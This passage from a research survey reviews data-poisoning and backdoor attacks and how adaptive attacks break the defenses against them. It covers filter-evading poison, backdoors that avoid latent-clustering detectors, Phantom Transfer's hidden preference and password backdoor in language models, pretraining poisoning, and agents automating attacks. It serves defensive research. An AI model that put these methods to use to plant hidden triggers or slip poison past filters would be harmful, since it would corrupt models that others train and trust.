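| Distance | Examples far from the average of their class | The attacker searches only among points the filter would keep |
| Slab | Examples far from that average, measured only along the line between the two class averages | The same |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Clustering |
| SVD | Examples that stick out from the few directions in which most of the data vary | Clustering |
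| Nearest neighbors | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbor | Clustering |

Clustering is the simpler of the two tricks. Poisoned examples placed close together pass the nearest-neighbor filter because they are one another's neighbors. The loss filter has a similar weakness, because fitting a group of examples lowers the total training loss more than fitting a single one. An attacker can get around the deletion of exact duplicates by adding a little random noise to each copy, which still keeps them close together.

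Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier, concentrating the poison in a few distinct examples need not reduce the damage, even though it leaves the attacker less freedom. If the region of allowed examples is convex, an attacker who can force a set of weights with scattered poison can also force it with copies of just two examples, one in each class.

Clustering does not help against the distance and slab filters. They depend on the class averages, which 3% of poison can barely move. Here the attacker has to solve a constrained problem:

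$$\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\ L(\hat\theta;D_{\text{test}})\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p)$$

D_c is the clean data, D_p the poison, F the set of examples the filter would keep, and θ̂ the defender's final weights. The poison affects the test loss L only through these weights, which depend on the poison in a complicated way. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible, so Koh and colleagues developed three approximations.

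The *influence attack* follows a gradient, as test-time attacks do. For a poisoned example x̃ with label ỹ, the gradient of the test loss is

$$\nabla_{\tilde x}L=-\,g^{\top}H^{-1}M(\tilde x,\tilde y)$$

M is the second derivative of the loss on x̃, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to x̃. It describes how moving x̃ changes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, is used to convert that change into a shift in the weights, and g converts the shift into a change in test loss. After each step, the attacker moves x̃ back to the nearest point that the filters allow. The attack is slow because H takes the most computation.

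The *KKT attack* starts from the other end. The attacker first picks a set of bad weights, θ_decoy, and then looks for poison that would make the defender learn them. Training stops where the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so the attacker needs

$$G_c(\theta_{\text{decoy}})+G_p(\theta_{\text{decoy}})=0$$

Here G_c is the sum of the loss gradients over the clean examples, and G_p is the same sum over the poisoned ones. Once the attacker has chosen the decoy, G_c is fixed and only G_p depends on the poison. To find decoys, Koh and colleagues trained models on the clean data plus some test examples with reversed labels. The resulting weights do badly on the test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well. Without that fit, 3% poison could not keep the model at those weights.

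In indiscriminate poisoning the test data resemble the training data, so the *min-max attack* replaces the test loss with the training loss. The attacker can then build the poison one example at a time, always adding the permitted example that the current model fits worst. The loss filter caught much of the poison from an earlier, simpler version of this attack and held the error to 10.0%. Koh and colleagues got the poison past the filter by requiring each example to fit well under a decoy model.

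The main test was a spam classifier trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron collection, so 3% poison amounts to about 124 emails. Without poison, the classifier's error was about 3%. Under the best filter, the influence attack raised it to 18.3%, the KKT attack to 22.5% and the min-max attack to 23.7%. The influence attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error, and the KKT attack took 27 seconds. On film reviews, error rose from 12% to 29%.

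Before this paper, the filters looked effective against existing attacks. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past them, because their designers had not considered defenses. Even after Koh and colleagues modified the usual gradient attack to keep its poison within the filters' limits, it could not raise the error on the Enron dataset above 10%.

However, the attack barely affected the error on a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens. Steinhardt and others had already proved that no attack with so little poison could do much harm there if the defender used the distance and slab filters together. The same filters are useless for another dataset. Of the five filters, only the loss filter recovered much of its value when the attacker guessed wrong about how the defender trained the model, for example by assuming a different loss function.

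All of these results concern linear models, which are far simpler than the networks in most later work. Koh and colleagues defeated five filters, but the survey lists only two broken defenses for their study because it counts papers rather than methods. The two papers are the one on the distance and slab filters and the earlier one on network traffic.

### Defenses that look inside the network

With deep networks, defenders could also look for outliers in an image's *latent representation*, the list of numbers that the network's final layer converts into an answer. When a network is trained on data with a backdoor, the representations of poisoned and clean images in the attacker's chosen class usually form two separate clusters. Several defenses therefore train a network on the suspect data, look for a class that splits in two, delete the smaller or more unusual cluster, and train again.

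In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether poisoned and clean samples always separate in a network's latent space. They attacked four defenses that depend on this separation: Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE. In their setup, the attacker can change only a small part of the training data, and the victim trains a network from scratch.

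Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why a network represents poisoned and clean images differently, and their attack removes both. The network can learn to respond so strongly to the trigger that this response outweighs everything else in the image. It can also learn the backdoor as a shortcut unrelated to the ordinary task, in which case it doesn't need to represent poisoned and clean images alike.

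Take the sign classifier and its yellow square again. In an ordinary attack, every training image with the square has the label "speed limit", so the network needs to look only at the square. Qi and colleagues put the trigger on images of every class and then leave a fraction η of them with their correct labels:

$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's class} & \text{with probability } 1-\eta\\ \text{the true class} & \text{with probability } \eta\end{cases}$$

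The trigger square alone no longer determines the answer, so the network has to combine it with other details of each image to fit the training data. This moves the representations of poisoned images closer to those of clean ones.

The correctly labeled images also weaken the backdoor. To make up for this, the attacker uses a faint or partial trigger in the training data and the full trigger at test time. In one version, the attacker blends a picture T faintly into each image x, giving (1 − α)x + αT. For training, the attacker cuts T into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each image, with α = 0.15. At test time, the attacker blends in the whole picture, with α = 0.2. In the other version, each training image gets one of four semi-transparent patches, and the test image gets two solid ones. Varying the trigger across training images also makes the poisoned images less likely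 to form a cluster.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabeled images in the training data. Without any defense, the blended trigger worked 76.5% of the time and the patches 97.5%.

| Defense | Blended trigger: poison removed | Blended trigger: attack success afterwards | Patches: poison removed | Patches: attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 13.3% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
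| Activation Clustering | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 78.2% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE's performance dropped the most. Qi and colleagues also ran six older attacks, and SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from each, leaving none with a success rate above 8%. Each of the other three defenses let at least one of the older attacks through with a success rate above 85%, so an existing attack would have been enough to raise doubts about them. Activation Clustering and SCAn, for instance, removed none of the poison from a plain blended trigger that dates from 2017.

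Both parts of the new attack are necessary. When Qi and colleagues left out the correctly labeled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison and reduced the blended attack's success to 9.1%. When they kept those images but used the same trigger throughout, the attack worked only 52.1% of the time even without a defense. Using less poison was not enough by itself, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the ordinary blended poison when there were only 50 poisoned images.

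The defenses began to detect the attack at about 1,000 mislabeled images, because with that many the network inevitably learned a strong response to the trigger. Qi and colleagues found that someone who already knew which images were poisoned could still see a difference between them and the clean ones, although a much smaller one than before. A better method of separating the two groups might therefore work where these four failed.

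The split between poisoned and clean images can also disappear without any effort by the attacker. *Contrastive learning* trains a network on unlabeled images to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that in networks trained this way, the representations of poisoned images overlap heavily with those of clean images of the target class. A defense that relies on the split therefore can't simply be reused for contrastive learning, though this doesn't break the defense if its designers claimed only that it works for ordinary labeled training.

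### Adversarial training as a defense against poison

Adversarial training, the method that survived the 2018 study of test-time defenses, also became a defense against indiscriminate poisoning that leaves labels correct. In this kind of poisoning, the attacker changes many or all of the training images by amounts too small to notice, and a network trained on them does badly on ordinary images. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) covers methods of this kind that people can use on their own images before publishing them, to make the images useless for training a model. It is reasonable to assume that these people control every image.

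There is a simple argument that adversarial training should stop this. Suppose the poison moves each clean image x by at most ε_poi, producing x_p, and the training procedure searches for the worst image within ε_adv of x_p. If ε_adv is at least as large as ε_poi, the clean image is one of the candidates in the search, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{\text{adv}}}L(f(x_p+\delta),y)\ \ge\ L(f(x),y)$$

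A network with a low worst-case loss on the poisoned images must then also have a low loss on the clean originals, even though the defender never sees them. By 2023 researchers generally agreed that such poison could do little harm to an adversarially trained model under this condition.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, disputed this. The inequality holds for any poison, but it protects the defender only if training can make the left-hand side small. Their poison makes images from different classes share features, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. One version pushes each image's representation away from the center of its own class, and the other pulls it toward the center of the nearest other class. Wen and colleagues found that these images are less useful for training whether or not the defender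 uses adversarial training.

Wen and colleagues report that the attack also works when the training search radius is larger than the poison's limit, not just equal to it, and when only some images are poisoned. It also works against networks the attacker had not seen and against stronger defenses, including some adapted to the attack, according to their report. They also combined it with older poison to harm ordinary and adversarially trained models at the same time.

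It is harder to say exactly what they broke than in the two earlier cases, because the target was a common belief about a general method, and "hardly harm" gives no specific number for an attacker to refute. It makes sense to add adversarial training to the list of broken defenses against indiscriminate poisoning, but only as one entry, and only for the claim that a large enough search radius makes it safe.

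The result also doesn't break a related defense. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to targeted poisoning and backdoors, and described it as a general approach that could extend to future attacks. Wen and colleagues attacked accuracy on ordinary images, so their success is weak evidence about whether an attacker could still plant a backdoor in a model trained with this defense. Similarly, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) concerns poison that weakens a model's resistance to test-time attacks, a different goal from lowering its ordinary accuracy.

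### Filtering text for language models

The attacks described so far leave something in the data that a defender could in principle recognize, such as a cluster or a faint trigger. In Phantom Transfer, which Draganov and colleagues published in 2026, individual examples may contain no visible sign of the attacker's aim. The victim is a company that trains a language model on questions and answers. The attacker wants the model to favor a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, without stating that preference anywhere in the data.

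The attack builds on *subliminal learning*, in which one language model passes a preference to another through text that seems unrelated to that preference. Earlier experiments suggested that this works only between models that share a starting point. Draganov and colleagues found a version that works across model families. They have one model write short, ordinary answers under the influence of the preference, then remove any answer that refers to its subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, which shows when someone asks them to name their favorite country or president.

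The attack survived eleven defenses, some of which had help that no real defender would have. In one, a language model received a full description of the attack, including its subject, and had to remove suspicious answers. Neither this nor rewording every answer consistently stopped the attack. The filters worked on other attacks, so they were not simply faulty. Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoor version, in which the preference appears only after a password, and the strongest filters failed against it too.

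The eleven surviving tests represent fewer than eleven broken defenses. One removes 10% of the examples at random and serves only as a control. Two are weaker and stronger versions of the same word-frequency filter, and another two are versions of the same language-model judge. One is a classifier that Draganov and colleagues trained themselves on examples of the poison, and it could identify the source of an answer from five possibilities only about 30% of the time.

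Strictly counted, Phantom Transfer adds no new published defense to the list of broken ones. Qi and colleagues had already beaten the three established backdoor defenses it tests (Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE) on images. Draganov and colleagues also ran these defenses in a different form, using representations from a separate, general-purpose text model instead of a network trained on the poisoned data. And the defenses' designers had claimed they would find triggers in training data, not a diffuse preference. Phantom Transfer still matters because it suggests that even a defender who knows how the poison works may not be able to filter it out, which casts doubt on the whole approach of filtering.

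The experiments also favor the attacker more than most image experiments do. Unless Draganov and colleagues state otherwise, every example in the dataset is poisoned. Success depends on the proportion of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. An attacker who could contribute only a small share of a company's data might therefore achieve little, even with many poisoned examples.

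The attack transfers unevenly between models. In tests on three other models, the share of answers that named the attacker's subject ranged from 6% to 96%, compared with zero after training on clean data. Susceptibility also varied widely by subject within a single model. One language model failed to produce effective pro-Stalin data, possibly because its training made it less likely to adopt that role.

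Defenders can also audit the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tried several audits, including asking the model directly about its preferences and having another model interview it. These sometimes detected the attack, but less reliably when the preference was hidden behind a password. The researchers recommend using such audits alongside records of where data came from, and their result is evidence against relying on data filters alone.

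### Is there really a gap?

Not everyone accepts that poisoning defenses have been broken less often than defenses against adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues open their 2025 study of language-model defenses by noting that attackers regularly break defenses against adversarial examples, and write that "a similar trend persists" in many other areas, including backdoor and poisoning defenses. They cite two papers for each of these two areas. Two of the four are by Qi and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, and the other two give the attacker more power than altering training data.

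In 2021, Geiping and colleagues wrote that every existing defense against poisoning had at least one of several flaws. The first they listed was being "easily overcome by adaptive attacks". They were introducing a rival defense, which gave them a reason to be severe.

Cinà and colleagues found so few adaptive attacks on poisoning defenses that they called for more. They also observed that existing attacks on backdoor defenses tend to target the same defenses. They could not say how well most of the 70-odd defenses in their survey would withstand adaptive attacks.

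Nasr and colleagues' account of what happens when someone attacks a defense seriously is compatible with Cinà and colleagues' observation that people rarely do. However, the evidence for a high failure rate is weaker than it appears. Four citations show that poisoning defenses can fail, but they are too few to show how often. Qi and colleagues chose their four targets because all four relied on the assumption they planned to undermine, so an attack that broke one was likely to break the rest. Koh and colleagues' result is more informative because they chose five filters that cover a range of methods, but they tested linear models and found one dataset on which the filters withstood the attack.

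Adding SCAn, SPECTRE and adversarial training to the 2022 table brings the list to eleven broken defenses, compared with 39 in the four large studies of test-time defenses. The list is certainly incomplete, since researchers often report defeating an older defense in passing when they present a new attack. Eight of the eleven are backdoor defenses, and all eight appeared before 2023, so the list includes none of the 135 papers on backdoor defenses that Abad and colleagues found for 2023 to 2025.

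## What it costs to attack a poisoning defense

A test-time attacker looks for a small change δ to one image x that raises the loss of a finished classifier, whose weights θ stay fixed:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

Each step usually takes one gradient, and the attacker can check immediately whether the classifier now gets the image wrong.

A poisoning attacker's choices change the weights themselves. Suppose the attacker wants the sign classifier to label one particular photograph of a stop sign, x_t, as "speed limit", written y_adv. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, give a general form of this problem, which for a single photograph is

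$$\min_{\Delta\in C} L(f_{\theta(\Delta)}(x_t),y_{\text{adv}})\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(f_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i)$$

Here Δ_i is the change to training image i, and the set C allows only small changes to a small share of the N training images. The problem is *bilevel* because the search for the best Δ contains a second search, for the weights that best fit the altered data. The second search is the victim's entire training run, so the attacker learns whether the poison worked only after training.

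### Why the exact gradient is out of reach

Early attacks targeted models whose inner problem the attacker could solve exactly, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). The approximations that Koh and colleagues used also rely on the simplicity of linear models.

Deep networks offer no such solution. Training moves the weights in many small steps, θ_{k+1} = θ_k − α∇_θL_train(θ_k, Δ), and the effect of the poison builds up along the way:

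$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\Delta}=(I-\alpha H_k)\,\frac{d\theta_k}{d\Delta}-\alpha M_k$$

H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights at step k, and M_k describes how the poison changes the gradient at that step. To compute the exact gradient, an attacker has to follow this recursion through all of training, which is roughly 100,000 steps in the CIFAR-10 experiments in *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020). For a network with 11 million weights, storing the weights from every step would take over 4 terabytes. The attacker can recompute the weights instead, but then each update to the poison takes more computation than a full training run.

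Even with unlimited memory, the exact gradient would be a poor guide, because numerical errors grow with each step and the gradient describes only one training run. The victim's run starts from different random weights and uses the images in a different order. Huang and colleagues found that poison made with a single network fits that network too closely and fails on newly trained ones. The attacker therefore needs poison that works on average over many possible training runs, just as an attack on a randomized test-time defense has to work on average over the defense's random choices.

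In 2017, Muñoz-González and others tried to differentiate through nearly all of training. The attack worked on simple models but not on deep networks, and they concluded that neural networks were "more resilient" to poisoning. Within three years, researchers had poisoned deep networks with cruder approximations.

### Three shortcuts

*Feature collision* leaves training out altogether. The attacker takes an ordinary training image, such as a photograph of a speed-limit sign, and alters it slightly until the network represents it almost exactly as it represents the target:

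$$\min_{x_p}\ \|\phi(x_p)-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2\quad\text{with } x_p \text{ close to the original image}$$

Here φ is the part of the network that turns an image into its latent representation. The poisoned image still looks like a speed-limit sign and has that label. When the victim trains a new final layer on it, the layer learns to classify its representation as a speed-limit sign, and so misclassifies the target stop sign, which has a similar representation. This attack takes little compute, but it works only if φ hardly changes after the attacker has made the poison. A victim who trains the whole network from scratch ends up with a different φ.

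*MetaPoison* looks ahead two training steps instead of 100,000. Starting from weights θ₀, the attacker computes

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0,X_p),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1,X_p)$$

and then moves the poisoned images X_p in the direction that lowers the attacker's loss at θ₂:

$$X_p\leftarrow X_p-\beta\,\nabla_{X_p}L(f_{\theta_2}(x_t),y_{\text{adv}})$$

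To stop the poison from fitting one network too closely, Huang and colleagues average this loss over 24 networks at different stages of training. The networks train a little further after each update, and each restarts from new random weights when it finishes training. Although the attack ignores everything after the second step, it still takes a lot of computation. According to *Witches' Brew*, making one set of poison takes as much work as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training, where an epoch is one pass through the data. Huang and colleagues wrote that the attack needs far more computing power than test-time attacks do, and hoped that this would give defenders some time.

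*Gradient matching*, the method of Geiping and colleagues, starts from an attack that would be easy if the victim allowed it. The attacker could add the target photograph to the training data with the wrong label, and training would do the rest. Clean-label poisoning rules this out, but the attacker can alter other images so that they push the weights in the same direction:

$$\min_{\Delta\in C}\ 1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_t),y_{\text{adv}}),\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i)\Big)$$

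P is the number of poisoned images, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. When they do, a training step that fits the poison also teaches the network to mislabel the target. The weights θ come from one clean, already trained network, which can be downloaded from the internet, so the search requires no training run. On ImageNet, the attack took less than 4 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), compared with an estimated 500 GPU-days for MetaPoison. The attack succeeded 80% of the time with changes to only 0.05% of the training images.

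The saving comes without a guarantee that the attack will work. Geiping and colleagues proved that training on the poison lowers the attacker's loss if the gradients stay aligned throughout and the training steps are small enough. But the attacker aligns them at only one set of weights and has to hope that they stay aligned as the weights change. The alignment carries over less well to a different kind of network. In one benchmark, poison made with a ResNet-18 network worked on 45% of targets when the victim also used ResNet-18, but on only 8% when the victim used VGG11. Making the poison with six networks of three designs raised the 8% to 35%.

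The next table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10 when the victim trains from scratch and the attacker alters 1% of the images. Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope are two versions of feature collision. The attacker could change pixels by up to 32 out of 256 levels when attacking the small network, and by up to 16 when attacking ResNet-18.

| Attack | Success on a small 6-layer network | Success on ResNet-18 |
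|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.8% | 3.8% |
| MetaPoison | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Gradient matching | 86.3% | 90.0% |

Both versions of feature collision almost always fail against ResNet-18 even without a defense, so a defense tested this way would seem to work almost perfectly even if it did nothing. A better attack, later developed by Geiping and colleagues, also got past existing defenses. They report that filters did little better than chance at identifying the poisoned images.

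### Why one training run is not enough

Anyone can reproduce a successful test-time attack on a fixed, deterministic classifier. But the same poisoned dataset may fool one network and not another, because training is random. Success also depends heavily on the choice of target, even within one pair of classes.

Experimenters therefore train many networks. Huang and colleagues chose 10 target images, made poison for each, and trained 6 networks on each poisoned dataset. Geiping and colleagues used 10 targets and 8 networks per target in their 2020 experiments. Even with 80 networks, one of their success rates, 32.5%, had a standard error of 12.3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to over 50%.

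One experiment tested gradient matching, a poisoning attack, with and without *data augmentation*, the routine practice of randomly shifting, cropping and flipping images during training. The attack succeeded every time when the victim did not use augmentation. When the victim used it and the attacker had not allowed for it, success fell to 32.5%. Success rose to 91.3% once the attacker applied random shifts and flips while making the poison. A tester who skipped this step might have credited a defense with protection that came from an ordinary training setting and that an attacker could easily overcome.

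### An illustrative budget

A rough calculation shows how much the repeated training adds. It counts one gradient for one image as one unit and uses round numbers typical of research on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

| Test | Calculation | Gradients | Multiple of the test-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time attack | 1,000 images × 100 steps | 100,000 | 1 |
| Backdoor, one trained network | 50,000 images × 40 epochs | 2 million | 20 |
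| Targeted poisoning | 100 targets × 8 networks × 2 million | 1.6 billion | 16,000 |

The backdoor test takes much less compute than the targeted one because a single trained network is enough to try the trigger on every test image. In targeted poisoning, each target needs its own poison, and each set of poison needs its own training runs. An indiscriminate attack is like a backdoor in this respect, since one trained network is enough to measure the loss of accuracy on the whole test set, although good poison may be harder to make. With eight networks to average out the randomness of training, the backdoor test would take 160 times as much compute as the test-time attack, but still only a hundredth as much as the targeted test.

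The table leaves out the computation needed to make the poison. Gradient matching with the 2020 settings takes 250 steps on 500 images from each of 8 random starting points, or 1 million gradients per target. For 100 targets, this adds about 6% to the 1.6 billion, though each of these steps takes more computation than an ordinary one because it differentiates a gradient. With MetaPoison, making the poison would take far more computation than the retraining. At 8,893 epochs per target, 100 targets would take about 44 billion gradients, and the whole test would take about 460,000 times as much computation as the test-time attack.

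Even with these multiples, the computation is manageable because the base is tiny. In their 2021 study of adversarial training against poison, Geiping and colleagues needed about 16 minutes to train an undefended ResNet-18 for 40 epochs on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, the test-time attack takes less than a minute, the backdoor test with eight networks takes about two hours, and the targeted test takes nine days. A university group can run one card for nine days, especially if it has several. Researchers have also accepted heavy computation to attack test-time defenses that required it. The attack on k-Winners Take All averaged 20,000 gradients at every step, so running it for 100 steps on 1,000 images would take 2 billion gradients, more than the whole targeted test.

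Computing time is therefore a much better explanation for the lack of broken defenses against targeted poisoning than for the small number of broken backdoor defenses. The known breaks fit this pattern, since none of the eleven broken defenses guards against targeted poisoning, but that may be because there are more backdoor defenses to break. Two hours of computing is little reason to leave so many backdoor defenses untested.

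### Fitting the attack to the defense

The budget above assumes that the attacker already knows how to make effective poison and that the defense doesn't slow down training. Neither assumption holds for the defense in the 2021 study, and attacking that defense is a good example of what an adaptive poisoning attack involves.

The defense poisons its own training data. It randomly splits each small batch of images into pretend targets and pretend poison, then runs five steps of gradient matching to alter the poison images so that they push the current network toward mislabeling the targets. It then trains the network on the altered images and the targets, all with their original labels. The network learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison, and ideally becomes less sensitive to poison in general.

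Poison made with an ordinary network fails badly against this defense, but Geiping and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence of the defense's strength. Almost any change to the training procedure would cause a mismatch between the attacker's network and the victim's. They tried two ways of adapting the attack. The better one was to train the attacker's network with exactly the same defense and settings, and then make the poison with that network. The other was to run the defense inside the loop that makes the poison, to make the poison withstand it. This weakened the attack instead, because the defense kept altering the images at random while the attacker was trying to improve them, which masked the gradient.

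The opposite choice worked against ordinary adversarial training. When the defense's limit on changes was smaller than the attacker's, Geiping and colleagues could defeat it by adding the same kind of changes while making the poison. An attacker can't easily predict which approach will work, so they have to try several.

Each attempt to break a poisoning defense is slow. Training with the defense took over 4 hours, 16 times as long as without it. An adaptive experiment needs two such runs, one for the attacker's network and one for the victim's, with about 5 minutes in between to make the poison, for a total of roughly 8 GPU-hours. Geiping and colleagues ran 20 experiments for each success rate they reported, so each rate took about 160 GPU-hours, or nearly a week on one GPU. A poisoning attacker who needs a second attempt, as Carlini and Wagner did with the best of the ten detectors they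 attacked, may have to wait another week to find out whether it worked.

The adaptive version of gradient matching succeeded in none of the 20 experiments, compared with 90% without the defense. This is a good result for the defense, but it is not conclusive, because an attack that works 14% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

Limited resources also made the tests weaker. Geiping and colleagues started each attack from only one random point, mostly because they had limited computing power, although they thought more starting points would help only a little. For MetaPoison, they downloaded poisoned datasets premade by its designers, so this attack was not adapted to the defense. It still succeeded 10% of the time. The defense's own designers ran all of these tests, so none counts as a serious public attack in the sense used here, even though several of the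 same people had invented gradient matching and MetaPoison.

### Cheap triggers and fine-tuning

Many backdoor attacks need no optimization. In one experiment from the 2021 study, the attacker pasted a 4-by-4-pixel patch into the corner of 5% of the training images, which took almost no computation. A patch of random noise worked 70% of the time, and a small Firefox logo worked 80% of the time. None of the three filters tested (Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and a nearest-neighbor filter) reduced either success rate by more than 3 percentage points. Qi and colleagues also designed their triggers by hand when they broke four defenses, and most of their computation went into training the networks.

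More than half of backdoor defenses act on a model after training, which further reduces the work needed to attack them. A tester can train one network with a backdoor and try dozens of these defenses on it. Adapting the backdoor to a particular defense may require retraining the network, but a first round of tests with existing attacks would show which defenses are worth retraining for.

Tests also take less computing time with *fine-tuning*, in which the victim adapts a downloaded network to new data instead of training one from scratch. If the victim retrains only the final layer, the attacker may know the rest of the network exactly, and feature collision becomes a strong attack. In the 2021 study, it succeeded every time when there was no defense. An adaptive experiment took about 70 minutes in this setting, about 2 hours when the victim adjusted every layer, and 8 hours when the victim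 trained from scratch. For language models, Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defenses with only a few thousand training examples.

A test that takes little compute in one setting doesn't settle a claim about another, though. The 2021 defense held up reasonably well against feature collision when only the final layer was retrained, but a designer who claims that a defense protects training from scratch can fairly ask for an attack in that setting.

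### AI agents as attackers

An adaptive attack takes labor as well as computing time. Someone has to read the defense's code, get it running and work out where it is weak, which can take an expert days. AI agents can now do some of this work.

AutoAdvExBench, the 2025 benchmark of test-time defenses, gives an agent the code for a defense, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each image. The agent succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half of its normal level. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps, which show where agents got stuck in early 2025. Of 51 implementations of real defenses, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 to run in a usable form and made 22 differentiable. Its single-step attack worked on 13, and its full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses that used an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library,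 because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

Later that year, Carlini and colleagues reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defenses by itself, compared with 37% for the agents combined. The combined agents also broke 87% of a second set of 24 defenses, which experts had rewritten as clear, short exercises, so untidy code was a bigger obstacle than the underlying ideas. Success on the benchmark is not quite the same as a published break, since Carlini and colleagues may have run some defenses in simplified form or with poor settings. But the attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense for the models in the first version of the benchmark.

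Agents have since developed new attacks as well as applying known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly modified and tested attacks on language models. The resulting attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods at jailbreaks and prompt injection, and also worked on other models and tasks. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) describes similar success with attacks that reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data, although 15% to 20% of the agents' designs did not run. Neither result is a break of a poisoning defense, but both suggest that the 2025 scores underestimate what agents can do now.

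*Claudini* attributes this success partly to the nature of the task. An attack on a finished model produces a score, so an agent can make a change, see whether the score improves, and repeat. Poisoning also produces a score, but much more slowly. In early 2025, an agent's entire attempt to attack a test-time defense took less than an hour on average. Against the adversarial training defense from the 2021 study, the same agent would wait 8 hours for the result of one experiment, and that result might be due to chance. Agents reduce the expertise an attack requires far more than the training it requires. They should therefore help most with attacks on backdoor defenses that act on finished models, where training is a small part of the work.

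### Tests at the scale of pretraining

All of the training times above are for small networks. Large language models start with *pretraining* on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to poison that text, so testing defenses in pretraining is important, but it is also very expensive.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest experiments of this kind in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when it sees a trigger phrase. The poison was simply ordinary text followed by the trigger and random words, so almost all of the cost was in training. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each combination of settings. About 250 poisoned documents were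 enough to plant the backdoor at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. The largest models in this experiment had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, so each needed about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly three million times as many as one 40-epoch run of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These models were undefended. To break a filter for pretraining data, a tester would have to train new models for every serious attempt, and few organizations outside the large AI companies could pay for that at full size.

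Smaller models may make such tests practical. A model with 600 million parameters needs only about 1/470 as much computation as the largest models did, if it trains on the same amount of text per parameter. The small models were a good guide to how the attack would work on the large ones, because the number of documents the attack needed hardly changed with model size. They may not be as good a guide to defenses, since a filter or a repair method could work at one size and fail at another.

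## What a poisoning attacker may fairly know and control

When an attack on a poisoning defense succeeds, the defense's designers can object that the attacker knew or controlled too much. Designers of test-time defenses can make this objection less easily, because the model is already trained when the attack begins. "Full knowledge" then means knowing the model's weights and the defense's code, and the attacker can run both before choosing an input. Only the random numbers that the defender draws anew for each input remain unknown.

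A poisoning attacker has to act before the model exists. The weights θ come out of a training run:

$$\theta = A(D_c\cup D_p;\,h,\,r)$$

An attacker with "full knowledge" might know all or only some of the training procedure A (including any defense), its settings h (such as the network's architecture) and the clean data D_c. The attacker usually can't know the random numbers r, which fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, because the owner draws them after the poison D_p is in place. The trained weights θ depend on r, so the attacker usually can't know them either. Two papers may therefore both describe tests against a fully informed attacker but use very different attackers.

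### What a threat model can grant

| Knowledge or power | When an attacker might have it | When an attacker might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| The defense | Its designers published the code | The owner keeps the choice of defense secret |
| Its settings | The owner uses the defaults | The owner tunes them privately |
| The architecture | The owner uses a standard network | The owner designs a new one |
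| The other training data | They come from a public collection | They come from private records |
| Random seeds | The owner reuses a published seed | The owner draws new ones |
| The target inputs | The attacker picks the target | The inputs are future ones that nobody has seen |
| A large share of the data | One supplier provides most of it | Thousands of people each provide a little |
| The labels | Contributors label their own images | The owner labels everything |
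| Training itself | The owner outsources it or downloads a model | The owner trains the model |

Published threat models combine these in many ways. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which introduced one of the filters that Qi and colleagues later broke, assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training algorithm, but that the user trains the model. *Diversity Matters* (2026), which presents a new attack, is stricter in that its attacker knows nothing about the architecture, the starting weights or the training procedure, though the attacker sees the whole clean training set and may relabel the images it poisons.

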